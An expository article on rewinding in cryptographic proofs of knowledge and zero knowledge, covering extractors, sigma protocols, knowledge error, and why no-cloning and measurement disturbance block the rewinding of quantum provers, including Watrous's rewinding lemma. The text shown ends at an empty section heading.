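# Rewinding a prover: why quantum states resist it and AI systems allow it

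## Proofs of knowledge and the extractor that rewinds the prover

In cryptography, rewinding means returning a party to an earlier saved state and running it again with a different message. Cryptographers use it to prove protocols secure, most of all proofs of knowledge. In a proof of knowledge, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that it knows a secret, called the witness. Rewinding is possible for ordinary programs and, in principle, for AI systems, because their weights and context are ordinary data. It is not possible in general for a quantum computer, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading such a state tends to change it.

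A proof of knowledge establishes more than the truth of a statement. *Quantum Proofs of Knowledge* (Unruh, 2012) gives the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that she has a signature from a certification authority without showing it to him. She has to prove that she knows a valid signature. Proving only that one exists would be useless to Bob, because a signature is a string of bits, and a valid string exists mathematically even if nobody has ever computed it.

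*On Σ-protocols* (Damgård, 2010) adopts a definition by Bellare and Goldreich under which a machine knows a piece of information if someone can use the machine to compute that information efficiently. This definition avoids the questions of whether the information must appear in the machine's memory at some point and, if it is encoded somewhere in the program instead, how anyone could tell. The algorithm that computes the information is called the extractor, and it usually works by rewinding the machine.

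### The graph isomorphism protocol

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one gives exactly the other, and the renaming, a permutation of the vertices, is called an isomorphism. Anyone who has the isomorphism can check it quickly, but Schoenmakers (2026), in *Cryptographic Protocols*, states the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find it from the two graphs alone for all graphs. The isomorphism can therefore serve as the witness.

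Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), gave a protocol for this case. Both parties see two graphs, G₀ and G₁. The prover also holds a secret permutation π that turns G₀ into G₁. One round has three messages:

1. Commitment: the prover picks a fresh random permutation τ, applies it to G₁ and sends the shuffled graph H.
2. Challenge: the verifier tosses a coin and sends the bit 0 or 1.
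3. Response: if the bit is 1, the prover sends τ, which turns G₁ into H. If the bit is 0, the prover sends the composition τ∘π (first π, then τ), which turns G₀ into H.

The verifier applies the permutation it has received to the graph that its bit picked out, and accepts if the result is H.

To illustrate the composition, let G₀ be the graph on four vertices with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and take the following permutations. Each row gives the new name of the vertex on the left.

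| Vertex | π (secret) | τ (fresh shuffle) | τ∘π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Then G₁ has the edges 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, and H has the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. Either response, τ or τ∘π, is by itself a uniformly random permutation and so carries no information about π. Someone who has both can recover π by applying τ∘π and then undoing τ. For example, τ∘π sends 1 to 4 and τ sends 3 to 4, so π must send 1 to 3. The other three vertices work the same way.

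The argument does not depend on how the prover came by its answers. Suppose that a prover, after committing to some graph H, can produce a permutation ρ₀ that turns G₀ into H and a permutation ρ₁ that turns G₁ into H. Applying ρ₀ and then the reverse of ρ₁ leads from G₀ to H to G₁, and that is an isomorphism. (If the graphs have symmetries it may be a different isomorphism from the one the prover started with, but any isomorphism will do as a witness.)

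A prover without a witness can still pass a round half the time by guessing the challenge in advance. It shuffles G₀ if it expects a 0 and G₁ if it expects a 1, and sends the result, H. It can then answer the challenge it guessed but not the other. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, no H is isomorphic to both, so no strategy does better. If the verifier must accept all of twenty independent rounds, the guesser's chance of passing falls below one in a million.

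### Sigma protocols and special soundness

A protocol made up of a commitment, a random challenge and a response is called a sigma protocol. A transcript is the record of these three messages, and it is accepting if the verifier accepts it. The challenge count C is the number of possible challenges, which is 2 in a single round of the graph protocol. A sigma protocol must meet three requirements. First, an honest prover must always convince the verifier. Second, an efficient algorithm must be able to imitate accepting transcripts for any given challenge, which is needed for zero knowledge, discussed below. Third, an efficient algorithm must be able to compute a witness from any two accepting transcripts with the same commitment and different challenges, a property called special soundness. In the graph protocol, that algorithm composes ρ₀ with the inverse of ρ₁.

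Schnorr's protocol, which opens Damgård's notes, has the same property. The public numbers are g and h = gʷ, computed modulo a large prime p, and the witness is the exponent w. The prover picks a random r and sends a = gʳ. The verifier sends a random number e. The prover returns z = r + ew, computed modulo q, where q is the order of g (the number of distinct powers of g). One response gives one equation in two unknowns, r and w, so it does not determine either. Two responses z and z′ to different challenges e and e′, with the same r, give w = (z − z′)/(e − e′). One short exchange in Schnorr's protocol can have more possible challenges than anyone could try, whereas the prover in the graph protocol must send a whole graph for a single bit of challenge.

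For some protocols, the extractor needs more than two transcripts. If a protocol has k-special soundness, the extractor can compute the witness from k accepting transcripts that have the same commitment and k different challenges.

### The extractor, step by step

Special soundness only helps someone who already has the transcripts, and a normal run of the protocol produces just one, so the extractor has to get the others from the prover. The Bellare–Goldreich definition gives the extractor rewindable black-box access, which means it may run the prover, send it messages, read its replies and return it to earlier points, but need not understand the prover's program.

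1. Run the prover until it has sent its commitment, and save its complete state at that moment, including any random bits that it has drawn.
2. Send a random challenge and record the response.
3. Restore the saved state. The prover is again in the position of having just sent the commitment, with no trace of the first challenge.
4. Send a new random challenge and record the response.
5. Go on restoring and asking until k accepting transcripts with different challenges are in hand, and compute the witness from them.

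Lecture notes from Stanford's course CS 355 treat an interactive program as a series of functions, each of which takes the program's private random bits and the messages so far and returns the next message. Rewinding the prover then means evaluating one of these functions again with the same random bits and a different challenge, which makes step 3 look almost trivial.

The number of runs the extractor needs depends on the success probability ε, the chance that the prover answers a random challenge acceptably from the saved state. Getting one acceptable answer takes 1/ε runs on average, so getting k of them takes about k/ε. If k = 2 and the prover succeeds one time in a hundred, the extractor obtains the witness after about 200 runs.

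That estimate ignores repeated challenges. Once the extractor has acceptable answers to j different challenges, a new random challenge brings a further one with probability ε − j/C, so the expected number of runs is the sum of 1/(ε − j/C) for j from 0 to k − 1. The correction is negligible when C is very large, but when C is small it can determine whether extraction is possible at all. For a prover in the graph protocol that answers both challenges, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3 runs (two, if the extractor simply sends the bit it has not yet tried). For a prover that can answer only one challenge, ε is 1/2 and the second term is 1/0, because rewinding to that state will never produce a second answer.

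The extractor therefore also has to cope with unlucky commitments. A prover that convinces the verifier half the time may be able to answer every challenge after half of its commitments, or half of the challenges after every commitment, and the extractor does not know which. Damgård represents the prover as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each possible setting of the prover's random bits and a column for each challenge. A 1 marks an accepting run, and ε is now the share of 1s in the whole table. The extractor needs two 1s in the same row, and if it lands on a row with only one, it would search that row forever. More than half of all the 1s lie in rows where at least a share ε/2 of the entries are 1s, so the first 1 that the extractor finds is probably in such a row. Damgård adds an "emergency break", a second process that stops the search after a random time proportional to 1/ε, and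 the extractor then starts again elsewhere. Each attempt succeeds with probability above 1/8 and the expected total stays proportional to 1/ε, provided that ε is at least 4/C. For smaller ε, he has the extractor search entire rows.

*Compressed Σ-protocol theory* (Attema, 2023) later gave tighter bounds, with an extractor that makes at most k runs on average and obtains a witness with probability at least ε − (k−1)/C. In the three-message case, the extractor runs the prover once and stops if the answer is unacceptable. Otherwise it keeps the commitment and tries other challenges, without repeating any, until it has k acceptable answers or no challenges are left. If the prover succeeds with probability p after this commitment, the extractor gets past the first run with probability p and then needs about (k−1)/p more runs. The factors of p cancel, so an attempt takes at most k runs on average,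 however the successes are distributed over commitments. Repeating attempts until one succeeds takes at most k/(ε − (k−1)/C) runs on average, which is again close to k/ε for large C.

An extractor limited to a fixed number of runs succeeds less often. If it may run the prover only twice, Attema's bound on its chance of getting two accepting transcripts is ε(ε − 1/C), roughly ε². For a prover that succeeds one time in a hundred, the extractor then obtains the witness in about one attempt in ten thousand.

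### Knowledge error

The quantity (k−1)/C is the protocol's knowledge error, the success probability that a prover can reach without knowing the witness. In the definition that Damgård uses, a protocol is a proof of knowledge with knowledge error κ if one extractor works for every prover whose success probability ε exceeds κ. The extractor's expected running time must be at most a polynomial in the statement's length, divided by ε − κ. The extractor may therefore take longer as ε approaches κ, and it need not work at all when ε is below κ.

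For one round of the graph protocol, κ is 1/2. Consider a prover that passes 51 percent of single rounds. A prover that could answer at most one of the two challenges after each commitment would pass at most half the rounds, so this one must be able to answer both after at least 2 percent of its commitments. An extractor that draws fresh commitments and tries both challenges on each will find such a commitment within about fifty draws on average, or a hundred runs of the prover. A prover that passes exactly half of the rounds may be guessing the challenge, in which case it may have no witness to extract.

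Attema points out that no better threshold is possible for protocols of this type, because the guessing strategy works against any three-message protocol if an algorithm can imitate its transcripts for a given challenge. A small knowledge error therefore requires a large number of possible challenges, C. Running t copies of the graph protocol in parallel, with one challenge bit each, gives C = 2ᵗ and a knowledge error of 1/2ᵗ.

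### Why the verifier cannot do the same

A security proof can rely on an extractor that nobody ever runs. Unruh gives a small example, which argues by contradiction. A certification authority signs the pair (Alice, a), where a is Alice's age. Alice later gives Bob a proof of knowledge of a signature on (Alice, a′) for some a′ of at least 21. Suppose that Alice is under 21 and that Bob still accepts with non-negligible probability. Then the extractor, applied to Alice, would output a signature on an age that the authority never certified. That would be a forgery, and the argument assumes that nobody can efficiently forge signatures. So an underage Alice cannot convince Bob, except with negligible probability. Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh, in *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (2014), accordingly say that rewinding happens in a "hypothetical execution".

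An extractor can get the witness out of the prover without the verifier being able to do the same. The Stanford notes explain that the extractor can rewind the prover, while the verifier only takes part in a live protocol. In the graph protocol, Bob gets one response to each H. When he asks again, Alice has moved on to a new round with a new τ, and he can't combine responses from different rounds to find π. If he could return her to the moment after her commitment, he would get both τ and τ∘π for the same H and could compute π from them. An honest prover who carelessly uses the same τ twice exposes π in the same way, as does a prover that someone can actually reset.

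### Zero knowledge and the simulator

A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier gains nothing from it beyond the conviction that the statement is true. Goldreich and colleagues make this exact with a simulator, an algorithm that does not have the witness and never talks to the prover. For every efficient verifier, including one that departs arbitrarily from the protocol, there must be an efficient simulator whose output no efficient test can distinguish from what that verifier would have seen in a real conversation. The conversation then teaches the verifier nothing more, because it could have produced such output itself by running the simulator.

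The simulator for the graph protocol also rewinds, but it rewinds the verifier. It guesses a bit, shuffles the corresponding graph with a random permutation, and sends the result to the verifier as H. If the verifier asks for the bit that the simulator guessed, the simulator can answer correctly because it knows the permutation, and it adds the round to its transcript. If the verifier asks for the other bit, the simulator discards the attempt, returns the verifier to its state before it received H, and tries again with a new guess.

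Since G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, a random shuffle of one has exactly the same distribution as a random shuffle of the other, so H gives the verifier no clue to the simulator's guess. The guess is therefore right with probability 1/2 however the verifier chooses its bit, and the simulator needs two attempts per round on average. Successful and failed attempts look the same to the verifier, so discarding the failed ones does not distort the transcript. UPC's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes* stress that the simulated transcripts match the real ones even when the verifier's bit depends on the graph it has been shown.

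Anyone could fabricate a transcript of the conversation, but a real verifier is still convinced because it saw H before it chose its bit and knows that nobody discarded failed attempts. A third party who only reads the transcript has neither assurance.

Goldreich and colleagues' simulator completes one round before starting the next, so twenty rounds take about forty attempts. If the twenty rounds ran in parallel, the simulator would have to guess all twenty bits at once and would need about a million attempts. Schnorr's protocol has the same problem because its challenge set is huge, and according to Damgård nobody has shown it to be zero-knowledge against cheating verifiers. It is zero-knowledge against an honest verifier, whose challenge is random and does not depend on the commitment. In that case the simulator can choose e and z first and then compute the commitment a = gᶻh⁻ᵉ. A larger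 challenge set therefore helps the extractor by lowering the knowledge error, but makes simulation harder when the verifier may cheat.

The extractor needs the responses from both runs, so it must keep the first one when it rewinds, whereas the simulator can forget everything about a failed attempt before trying again. This difference doesn't matter when the parties are classical (non-quantum), because reading a response doesn't damage the saved state.

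### The quantum notions that matter here

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (Broadbent and Schaffner, 2015) describes its state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two values of a bit and the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of the two values. A register of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits.

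Measuring a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state that corresponds to the outcome. For example, measuring 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. If the outcome is 1, the qubit is now in the state |1⟩, every further measurement gives 1, and the numbers 0.6 and 0.8 can no longer be recovered from it.

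Between measurements, a quantum system evolves by unitary operations, which are linear and reversible and keep the total probability at 1. One of them, the Hadamard gate, replaces the amplitudes α and β with (α + β)/√2 and (α − β)/√2, so it turns 0.6 and 0.8 into roughly 0.99 and −0.14. A second Hadamard gate restores 0.6 and 0.8 exactly, and a final measurement gives 0 with probability 0.36, as before. If someone measures the qubit between the two gates, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.98, so the observer learns very little. But the measurement leaves the qubit in either |0⟩ or |1⟩. The second gate turns either state into one with amplitudes of equal size, and the final measurement gives 0 with probability 0.5. The second gate still reverses the first correctly, but it acts on a state that the measurement has changed.

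The last notion is entanglement, in which two systems have a joint state that cannot be described by giving a separate state for each. The simplest example is the two-qubit state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring the first qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves the second qubit with the same value, although nobody has touched it. When a quantum prover answers a challenge, its response may be entangled with its private memory, in which case a verifier or an extractor that measures the response also alters the memory.

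## Why the state of a quantum prover cannot be saved and reused

The extractor for a classical prover saves the prover's state after the commitment and restores it before each new challenge. In general, an extractor cannot do this with a quantum prover. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains that the extractor has only one copy of the state, and that measuring a response may damage that copy irreversibly. The difficulty comes from how a quantum party stores information, not from the speed of quantum computers, and Broadbent and Schaffner stress that it arises even in protocols whose messages are all classical. Basing a protocol on a problem that quantum computers cannot solve therefore does not repair a security proof that relies on rewinding.

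Van de Graaf first noticed the problem with rewinding in 1997, as Watrous (2008) reports in *Zero-Knowledge Against Quantum Attacks*. It arose in zero knowledge, where the simulator has to rewind the verifier. For about a decade, nobody could show that any non-trivial protocol was zero-knowledge against quantum verifiers, except in restricted settings. Watrous then found conditions under which a simulator can rewind a quantum verifier.

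### The no-cloning theorem

Suppose that a machine A could copy any qubit. It takes the qubit and a blank one in the state |0⟩, and returns two qubits in the state of the original. In particular, it must turn |0⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so these two cases already determine what A does to the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The result is

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

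whereas two separate copies of the superposition would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

These states are different, because measuring both qubits always gives equal bits for the first state but gives unequal bits half the time for the second. So A does not exist.

The machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly, which is why computers can copy ordinary data. Anyone who has a full description of a state can still prepare it as often as they like. The theorem applies to a state that arrives without its description, because measuring the state cannot supply one.

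### Copying, disturbance and fresh preparation

Rewinding a quantum prover fails because the extractor cannot copy the prover's state, read a response without disturbing the state, or prepare the same state again from the beginning. No-cloning alone would not stop the extractor. If reading a response left the state intact, one copy would be enough for any number of challenges, and if the extractor could prepare the state again, it would not need to copy it.

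If the prover's response is entangled with its memory, reading the response disturbs the memory. This may destroy the state from which the prover could have answered another challenge.

Preparing the prover's state afresh fails because the commitment is the result of a measurement. An extractor can rerun a classical prover with the same coin tosses and get the same commitment. But a quantum prover in the graph protocol needs no coin tosses. It can prepare an equal superposition of all permutations τ, each paired with the graph into which τ turns G₁, and then measure only the graph. The outcome is the commitment H, and the prover's memory is left in a superposition of the permutations that turn G₁ into H. The extractor has no record that it could use to get H again.

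In the four-vertex example from the previous section, the 24 permutations produce 12 different graphs, so a second run gives the same H one time in twelve. For a graph with 20 vertices and no symmetries, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, equally likely outcomes. Special soundness requires two responses to the same H, so starting again almost never helps with a graph this large. Building the superposition directly for a given H would require finding the permutations that turn G₁ into H, which is the graph isomorphism problem. The prover may also have started with a quantum state from elsewhere. Watrous mentions information left over from an earlier run of a protocol, which the party doing the rewinding cannot recreate.

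### What an extractor can still do

Unitary operations are reversible, so an extractor can run a prover backwards as long as nobody has measured anything. Vidick and Zhang (2020), in *Classical proofs of quantum knowledge*, follow Unruh in treating the prover as a unitary operation U on two registers, one for its private memory and one for messages. The extractor may apply U or its inverse and may put any state into the message register, even a superposition of several challenges, but it can access the memory only through U and its inverse. Treating the prover as unitary loses no generality, because a standard technique turns any measurement the prover makes along the way into a unitary step, leaving the reading of the message as the only true measurement.

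If the extractor puts in a challenge, applies U and then applies the inverse, the prover is back exactly where it was, but the extractor has learned nothing. It needs at least one bit, namely whether the response was acceptable. Chiesa and colleagues therefore consider a test with three steps:

1. Run the prover on the challenge r.
2. Measure only whether the message register holds an acceptable response, without reading which one.
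3. Run the prover backwards.

The test is a measurement with two outcomes, and by the gentle measurement lemma it changes the state little if one of them was nearly certain beforehand. Suppose that this outcome had probability 1 − δ and that it occurs. The new state is the part of the old one that agrees with the outcome, rescaled to length 1, and its overlap (inner product) with the old state is √(1 − δ). By the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequalities, which Watrous lists among his tools, the trace distance between the two states is then at most √δ. The probability of any later event can change by at most this distance, so if the outcome was 99.99 percent certain, no later probability shifts by more than 0.01.

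The qubit measured between two Hadamard gates in the previous section comes close to this limit. The likely outcome had probability 0.98, so δ is 0.02 and √δ is about 0.141. When that outcome occurred, the probability of a final 0 moved from 0.36 to 0.5, a shift of 0.14. Because of the square root, a measurement that reveals very little can still noticeably disturb the state.

The damage from several measurements can also add up, and the simple estimate for m of them is m√δ. *Quantum Event Learning and Gentle Random Measurements* (Bene Watts and Bostanci, 2022) proves a better bound for projective two-outcome measurements (which give the same result if repeated at once) applied in random order. The expected disturbance is at most the square root of the probability that at least one of them accepts, so a long series of tests does little damage if it is very unlikely that any of them accepts.

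In extraction, the lemma applies only to the yes-or-no test of whether a response is acceptable, and only when the prover almost always passes. Reading the response itself can still destroy the state, because there may be many acceptable responses, none of them nearly certain. If the prover has a small success probability ε, even the yes-or-no test greatly disturbs the state whenever the answer is yes.

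### A prover that wears out under questioning

A classical extractor can handle a small ε by running more trials, since k/ε trials yield about k successes. Chiesa and colleagues use an example they adapted from Zhandry's *Schrödinger's Pirate* to show that a quantum extractor using the three-step test cannot do the same, even with somewhat more trials.

The prover starts in the state |0⟩, and each challenge r has its own additional basis state |r⟩. The test for r checks whether the prover is in the state √ε|0⟩ + √(1−ε)|r⟩. The prover passes with probability equal to the squared overlap between that state and |0⟩, which is ε for every r. On its first answer, it does as well as a classical prover with success probability ε.

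Now suppose that after some trials the prover's state has amplitude a on |0⟩, with the rest on basis states that belong to earlier challenges. A new challenge overlaps with this state only through |0⟩, so it succeeds with probability εa². What happens to the weight on |0⟩, the squared amplitude a², depends on the outcome:

- After a success, the state is √ε|0⟩ + √(1−ε)|r⟩, and the weight on |0⟩ is ε.
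- After a failure, the measurement has removed the part of the state that would have succeeded. This reduces the amplitude on |0⟩ from a to a(1−ε), before rescaling.

The expected weight over the two outcomes is a²(ε² + (1−ε)²). Each trial therefore multiplies the expected weight by the same factor below 1, and trial j succeeds with probability ε(ε² + (1−ε)²)^(j−1). Summing over all j gives 1/(2 − 2ε), which is the most successes anyone can expect from this prover, however many distinct challenges they try.

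For ε = 0.1, the factor is 0.82 and the limit is about 0.56:

| Trial | Chance that this trial succeeds | Expected successes so far | Expected successes so far, classical prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 100 | below 0.000000001 | 0.56 | 10 |

A success lowers the chance of succeeding on the next new challenge more than a failure does. That chance is ε², or one in a hundred, after a first success and ε(1−ε), or nine in a hundred, after a first failure. The probability of two successes in the first two trials is therefore one in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred for the classical prover. Repeating the same challenge immediately gives the same outcome, but this doesn't help an extractor that needs different challenges. When the number of possible challenges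 is very large, random ones practically never repeat.

Zhandry's own subject was traitor tracing, in which a distributor of encrypted content finds a pirate decoder and wants to identify the customer whose key is inside it. Classical tracing methods run the decoder on many test messages. A quantum decoder may stop working after the first few, so Zhandry calls such decoders "live" or "dead" instead of good or bad. Even a quantum decoder's success probability is hard to define. Suppose a decoder is an equal superposition of a program that always decrypts a one-bit message and a program that guesses. It gets the first message right with probability 3/4, but measuring its success probability gives either 1 or 1/2.

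The example rules out only plain repetition. Anyone who knew that the prover had started in |0⟩ could prepare |0⟩ again. For a general prover, whose starting state is unknown, Chiesa and colleagues found a way to restore the success probability after each trial without restoring the state.

### Witnesses that are quantum states

So far the witness has been an ordinary string, and only the prover's memory has been quantum. Vidick and Zhang ask what happens if the witness is a quantum state while the verifier and all the messages remain classical. Their main example is Wiesner's quantum money. A bank makes a banknote from n qubits, each chosen at random from |0⟩, |1⟩, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and keeps a secret classical record of its choices. The first two states belong to the standard basis and the other two to the Hadamard basis. To check a note remotely, the bank sends a random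 string assigning a basis to each qubit. The holder measures each qubit in the assigned basis and reports the results, and the bank checks the results for the qubits it had prepared in that basis. Measuring the note destroys it, and nobody with only one note can pass twice.

For such a protocol to be a proof of knowledge, its extractor must output the note itself. Classical transcripts are unlikely to be enough, since rebuilding an unknown state from measurement results can take an enormous number of copies. Vidick and Zhang's extractor therefore needs the full access to the prover described above, including the ability to send challenges in superposition.

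An extractor cannot simply run the prover on one random challenge up to the final measurement and take the qubits that it is about to measure. The prover might first apply bit flips to some of the qubits assigned to the Hadamard basis. These flips do not change the results in that basis, so the prover still passes every time, but the qubits are almost certainly no longer the note. Vidick and Zhang instead imagine that the bank had kept one half of each of n entangled pairs and sent the other halves as the banknote. The prover could not tell the difference. A known theorem then implies that a prover who passes with high probability must hold those other halves, up to a local operation that the extractor can carry out to recover the note.

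They also show that a proof of this kind must use up the witness. They call an interaction non-destructive if, for every choice of the verifier's random bits, the whole exchange acts on the prover as a unitary operation, including the reading of the messages. The prover's answers are then fully determined by the questions, and anyone can undo the exchange afterwards. Suppose that a prover can pass a secure protocol in this way. An adversary with unlimited computing power can then clone the witness:

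1. Play the protocol, record the answers, undo everything and play again, until every possible sequence of questions has come up.
2. Write the answers into a table. The table is classical, so the adversary can copy it.
3. For each copy of the table, search for a starting state from which the prover would give exactly these answers. At least one exists, because the original state is one.
4. Run the extractor on each of the two states, and obtain two witnesses.

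If a single extracted witness passes the test with probability above 1 − η, two extracted witnesses both pass with probability above 1 − 2η, less a negligible amount. This contradicts the security of quantum money that is secure even against unlimited computing power, so no such non-destructive proof exists for it. Anyone who could rewind the prover and question it without limit would learn enough to duplicate its secret state.

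A non-interactive classical proof of possession is therefore impossible for such money, since a prover that receives no questions can always make its part non-destructive. With an ordinary witness, though, the prover can simply send the string. Vidick and Zhang expect a version of the result to hold for protocols that damage the state only slightly, with the minimum damage depending on how unpredictable the questions are, but they only sketch it. The adversary also needs a vast number of runs, so we can conclude little from the result about witnesses that unlimited computing power could produce anyway.

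The protocols that Vidick and Zhang analyse for quantum money have a knowledge error close to 1. Repeating them reduces this error, but the honest prover needs a fresh copy of the witness each time because the proof is destructive.

Broadbent, Grilo and colleagues (2025), in *A classical proof of quantum knowledge for multi-prover interactive proof systems*, extend the definition to a classical verifier who questions two quantum provers that share entanglement but cannot communicate. The witness is a low-energy state of a given physical system. In the honest protocol, the first prover teleports this state to the second, using their entanglement and some classical bits. The extractor has the first prover teleport the state, swaps its own register with the second prover's, and uses the classical bits to correct the result. The new analysis shows that the provers had a low-energy state, whereas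 earlier protocols of this type showed only that one exists. It needs no assumption about the provers' computing power.

*A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (Bartusek, Jawale and colleagues, 2025) allows the proof to be quantum, so Vidick and Zhang's result on non-interactive proofs does not apply. The prover sends an encoded version of its witness in a single message, which anyone can check. The extractor chooses the protocol's public random string, which lets it decode the witness from that message without running the prover again. The protocol's security depends on a heuristic assumption about program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it reveals only its input and output behaviour.

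## Watrous's rewinding lemma and zero knowledge against quantum verifiers

The simulator for the graph isomorphism protocol guesses the verifier's bit and must rewind the verifier whenever the guess is wrong, which happens half the time. But a quantum verifier may start with a state |ψ⟩ that the simulator can neither copy nor prepare again. Checking the guess requires a measurement, which may change |ψ⟩.

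Watrous nevertheless kept the classical definition of zero knowledge almost unchanged. The simulator is also quantum, starts from the same |ψ⟩ as the verifier, and must imitate the state the verifier would hold after a real conversation. The definition also allows |ψ⟩ to be entangled with a system that the simulator never touches. Without this condition, the definition would be too weak, because two operations can give almost identical results on every unentangled input even though someone who holds a system entangled with the input can tell them apart perfectly. A protocol with classical messages that meets this definition has post-quantum zero knowledge.

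### Undo, reflect and redo

Watrous's simulator first carries out a whole attempt as one unitary operation Q, without measuring anything. Q acts on |ψ⟩ and a workspace of zeros. It prepares an equal superposition of both guesses and all permutations, each with its graph H, and runs the verifier on H. It then sets one qubit to 0 if the verifier's bit matches the guess and to 1 if it does not. The result is

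Q|ψ⟩|0…0⟩ = √p |0⟩|φ₀⟩ + √(1−p) |1⟩|φ₁⟩,

where p is the probability of a match and |φ₀⟩ is the state that a successful simulation leaves. The simulator measures only the first qubit. If the outcome is 0, it has |φ₀⟩ and can stop. If the outcome is 1, it takes three more steps:

1. Undo: apply the inverse of Q.
2. Reflect: reverse the sign of every part of the state in which the workspace is not all zeros.
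3. Redo: apply Q again and measure the first qubit.

Without the reflection, the first and last steps would cancel and the outcome would be 1 again. To see what the reflection does, write Good for |0⟩|φ₀⟩ and Bad for |1⟩|φ₁⟩. These two states are perpendicular, and they span a plane. The state before the first measurement, which we can call Start, lies in this plane at an angle θ from Bad, with sin θ = √p. After a failure the simulator holds Bad. Together the three steps reflect Bad in the line through Start, so it ends up at an angle 2θ from where it was:

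sin 2θ · Good + cos 2θ · Bad = 2√(p(1−p)) · Good + (1−2p) · Bad.

The second measurement therefore finds Good with probability 4p(1−p). When p is 1/2, θ is 45 degrees and the reflected state is exactly Good, so the second attempt always succeeds. For other values of p the second attempt can fail, but then the simulator holds Bad again and can repeat the three steps with the same chance of success. The chance that it still has not succeeded after t repetitions is (1−p)(1−2p)²ᵗ. For p = 1/4 and t = 10, this is less than one in a million.

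For small p, a redo succeeds almost four times as often as a fresh attempt. For p above 3/4, it succeeds less often than a fresh attempt, which is why the lemma's running time depends on p(1−p) rather than on p alone.

### The condition on the verifier's state

The simulator doesn't know |ψ⟩, so it cannot choose to reflect in the line through Start. Step 2 must treat all verifier states alike, so it leaves every state with an empty workspace unchanged. This acts as the right reflection only if undoing Bad gives a state whose empty-workspace part is proportional to |ψ⟩. Watrous's calculation shows that this part is exactly √(1−p)|ψ⟩, provided that p is the same for every possible |ψ⟩.

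If p varies with |ψ⟩, a failure changes the verifier's state. Suppose |ψ⟩ is an equal superposition of |a⟩ and |b⟩, and the guess succeeds with probability 0.9 from |a⟩ and 0.1 from |b⟩, the highest and lowest values for any state. After a failure and the undo step, the part with an empty workspace is proportional to 0.1|a⟩ + 0.9|b⟩. The state has shifted toward |b⟩ because the failure was evidence that the verifier was in |b⟩. When p is constant, the outcome carries no information about |ψ⟩, so the simulator can learn the outcome without permanently changing the state.

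By the lemma, if p is constant and strictly between 0 and 1, then for any δ > 0 the procedure outputs a state whose squared fidelity with |φ₀⟩ is at least 1 − δ. (Squared fidelity is the probability that the output would pass a perfect test for being |φ₀⟩.) The procedure needs about log(1/δ)/(4p(1−p)) redos, so the error falls exponentially with the number of redos. Each redo runs Q once forwards and once backwards.

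A second version allows p to vary a little. Suppose that p always lies within δ of some fixed value q and never falls below a bound p₀, with p₀(1−p₀) no larger than q(1−q). The same procedure, with p₀ in place of p, reaches a squared fidelity of at least

1 − 16δ log²(1/δ) / (p₀²(1−p₀)²).

For example, if p stays within 10⁻¹² of 1/2 and p₀ is 1/4, the squared fidelity is greater than 1 − 10⁻⁶.

The procedure resembles Grover's quantum search algorithm, but it loses Grover's quadratic speed-up because it makes a measurement in each repetition. Watrous saw no reason to recover the speed-up, since a simulator is used only in the security proof.

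### Why the condition holds for graph isomorphism and three-colouring

In the graph protocol, p is exactly 1/2 for every verifier and every |ψ⟩. As in the classical case, H reveals nothing about the simulator's guess, and the verifier's quantum state cannot change that. The simulator thus finishes after at most one redo and reproduces the real conversation perfectly. This improves on the classical result, since nobody knew whether a classical simulator could be perfect and also finish within a fixed polynomial time. Later rounds pose no new problem, because the state the verifier holds after one round is its |ψ⟩ for the next.

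Watrous also covered a protocol by Goldreich and colleagues for three-colouring, the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The protocol uses a commitment scheme, which lets a party seal a value and open it later but not change it. In each round the prover swaps the colours at random and seals the colour of every vertex. The verifier picks an edge, and the prover opens the colours at its two ends, which must differ. The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will pick, then seals two different colours at its ends and arbitrary colours elsewhere. For a graph with m edges, the guess is right with probability close to 1/m. This probability varies slightly with the verifier's state, because the seals hide the colours only from efficient algorithms, so Watrous needed the second version of the lemma. He also had to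 assume that the seals are secure against quantum computers.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so any problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) can be efficiently translated into it. The result therefore gives post-quantum zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP. The proofs are long, however, because a prover without a valid colouring of a graph with m edges can pass a single round with probability of roughly 1 − 1/m. The protocol runs m² rounds in sequence to reduce the chance of successful cheating to about e⁻ᵐ, so a graph with 100 edges takes 10,000 rounds.

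Running the rounds in parallel would shorten the conversation, but it would make this simulator too slow, as it does the classical one. With twenty parallel rounds of the graph protocol, p is 2⁻²⁰ and the simulator needs on the order of 260,000 redos.

### Simulators that have to remember an earlier run

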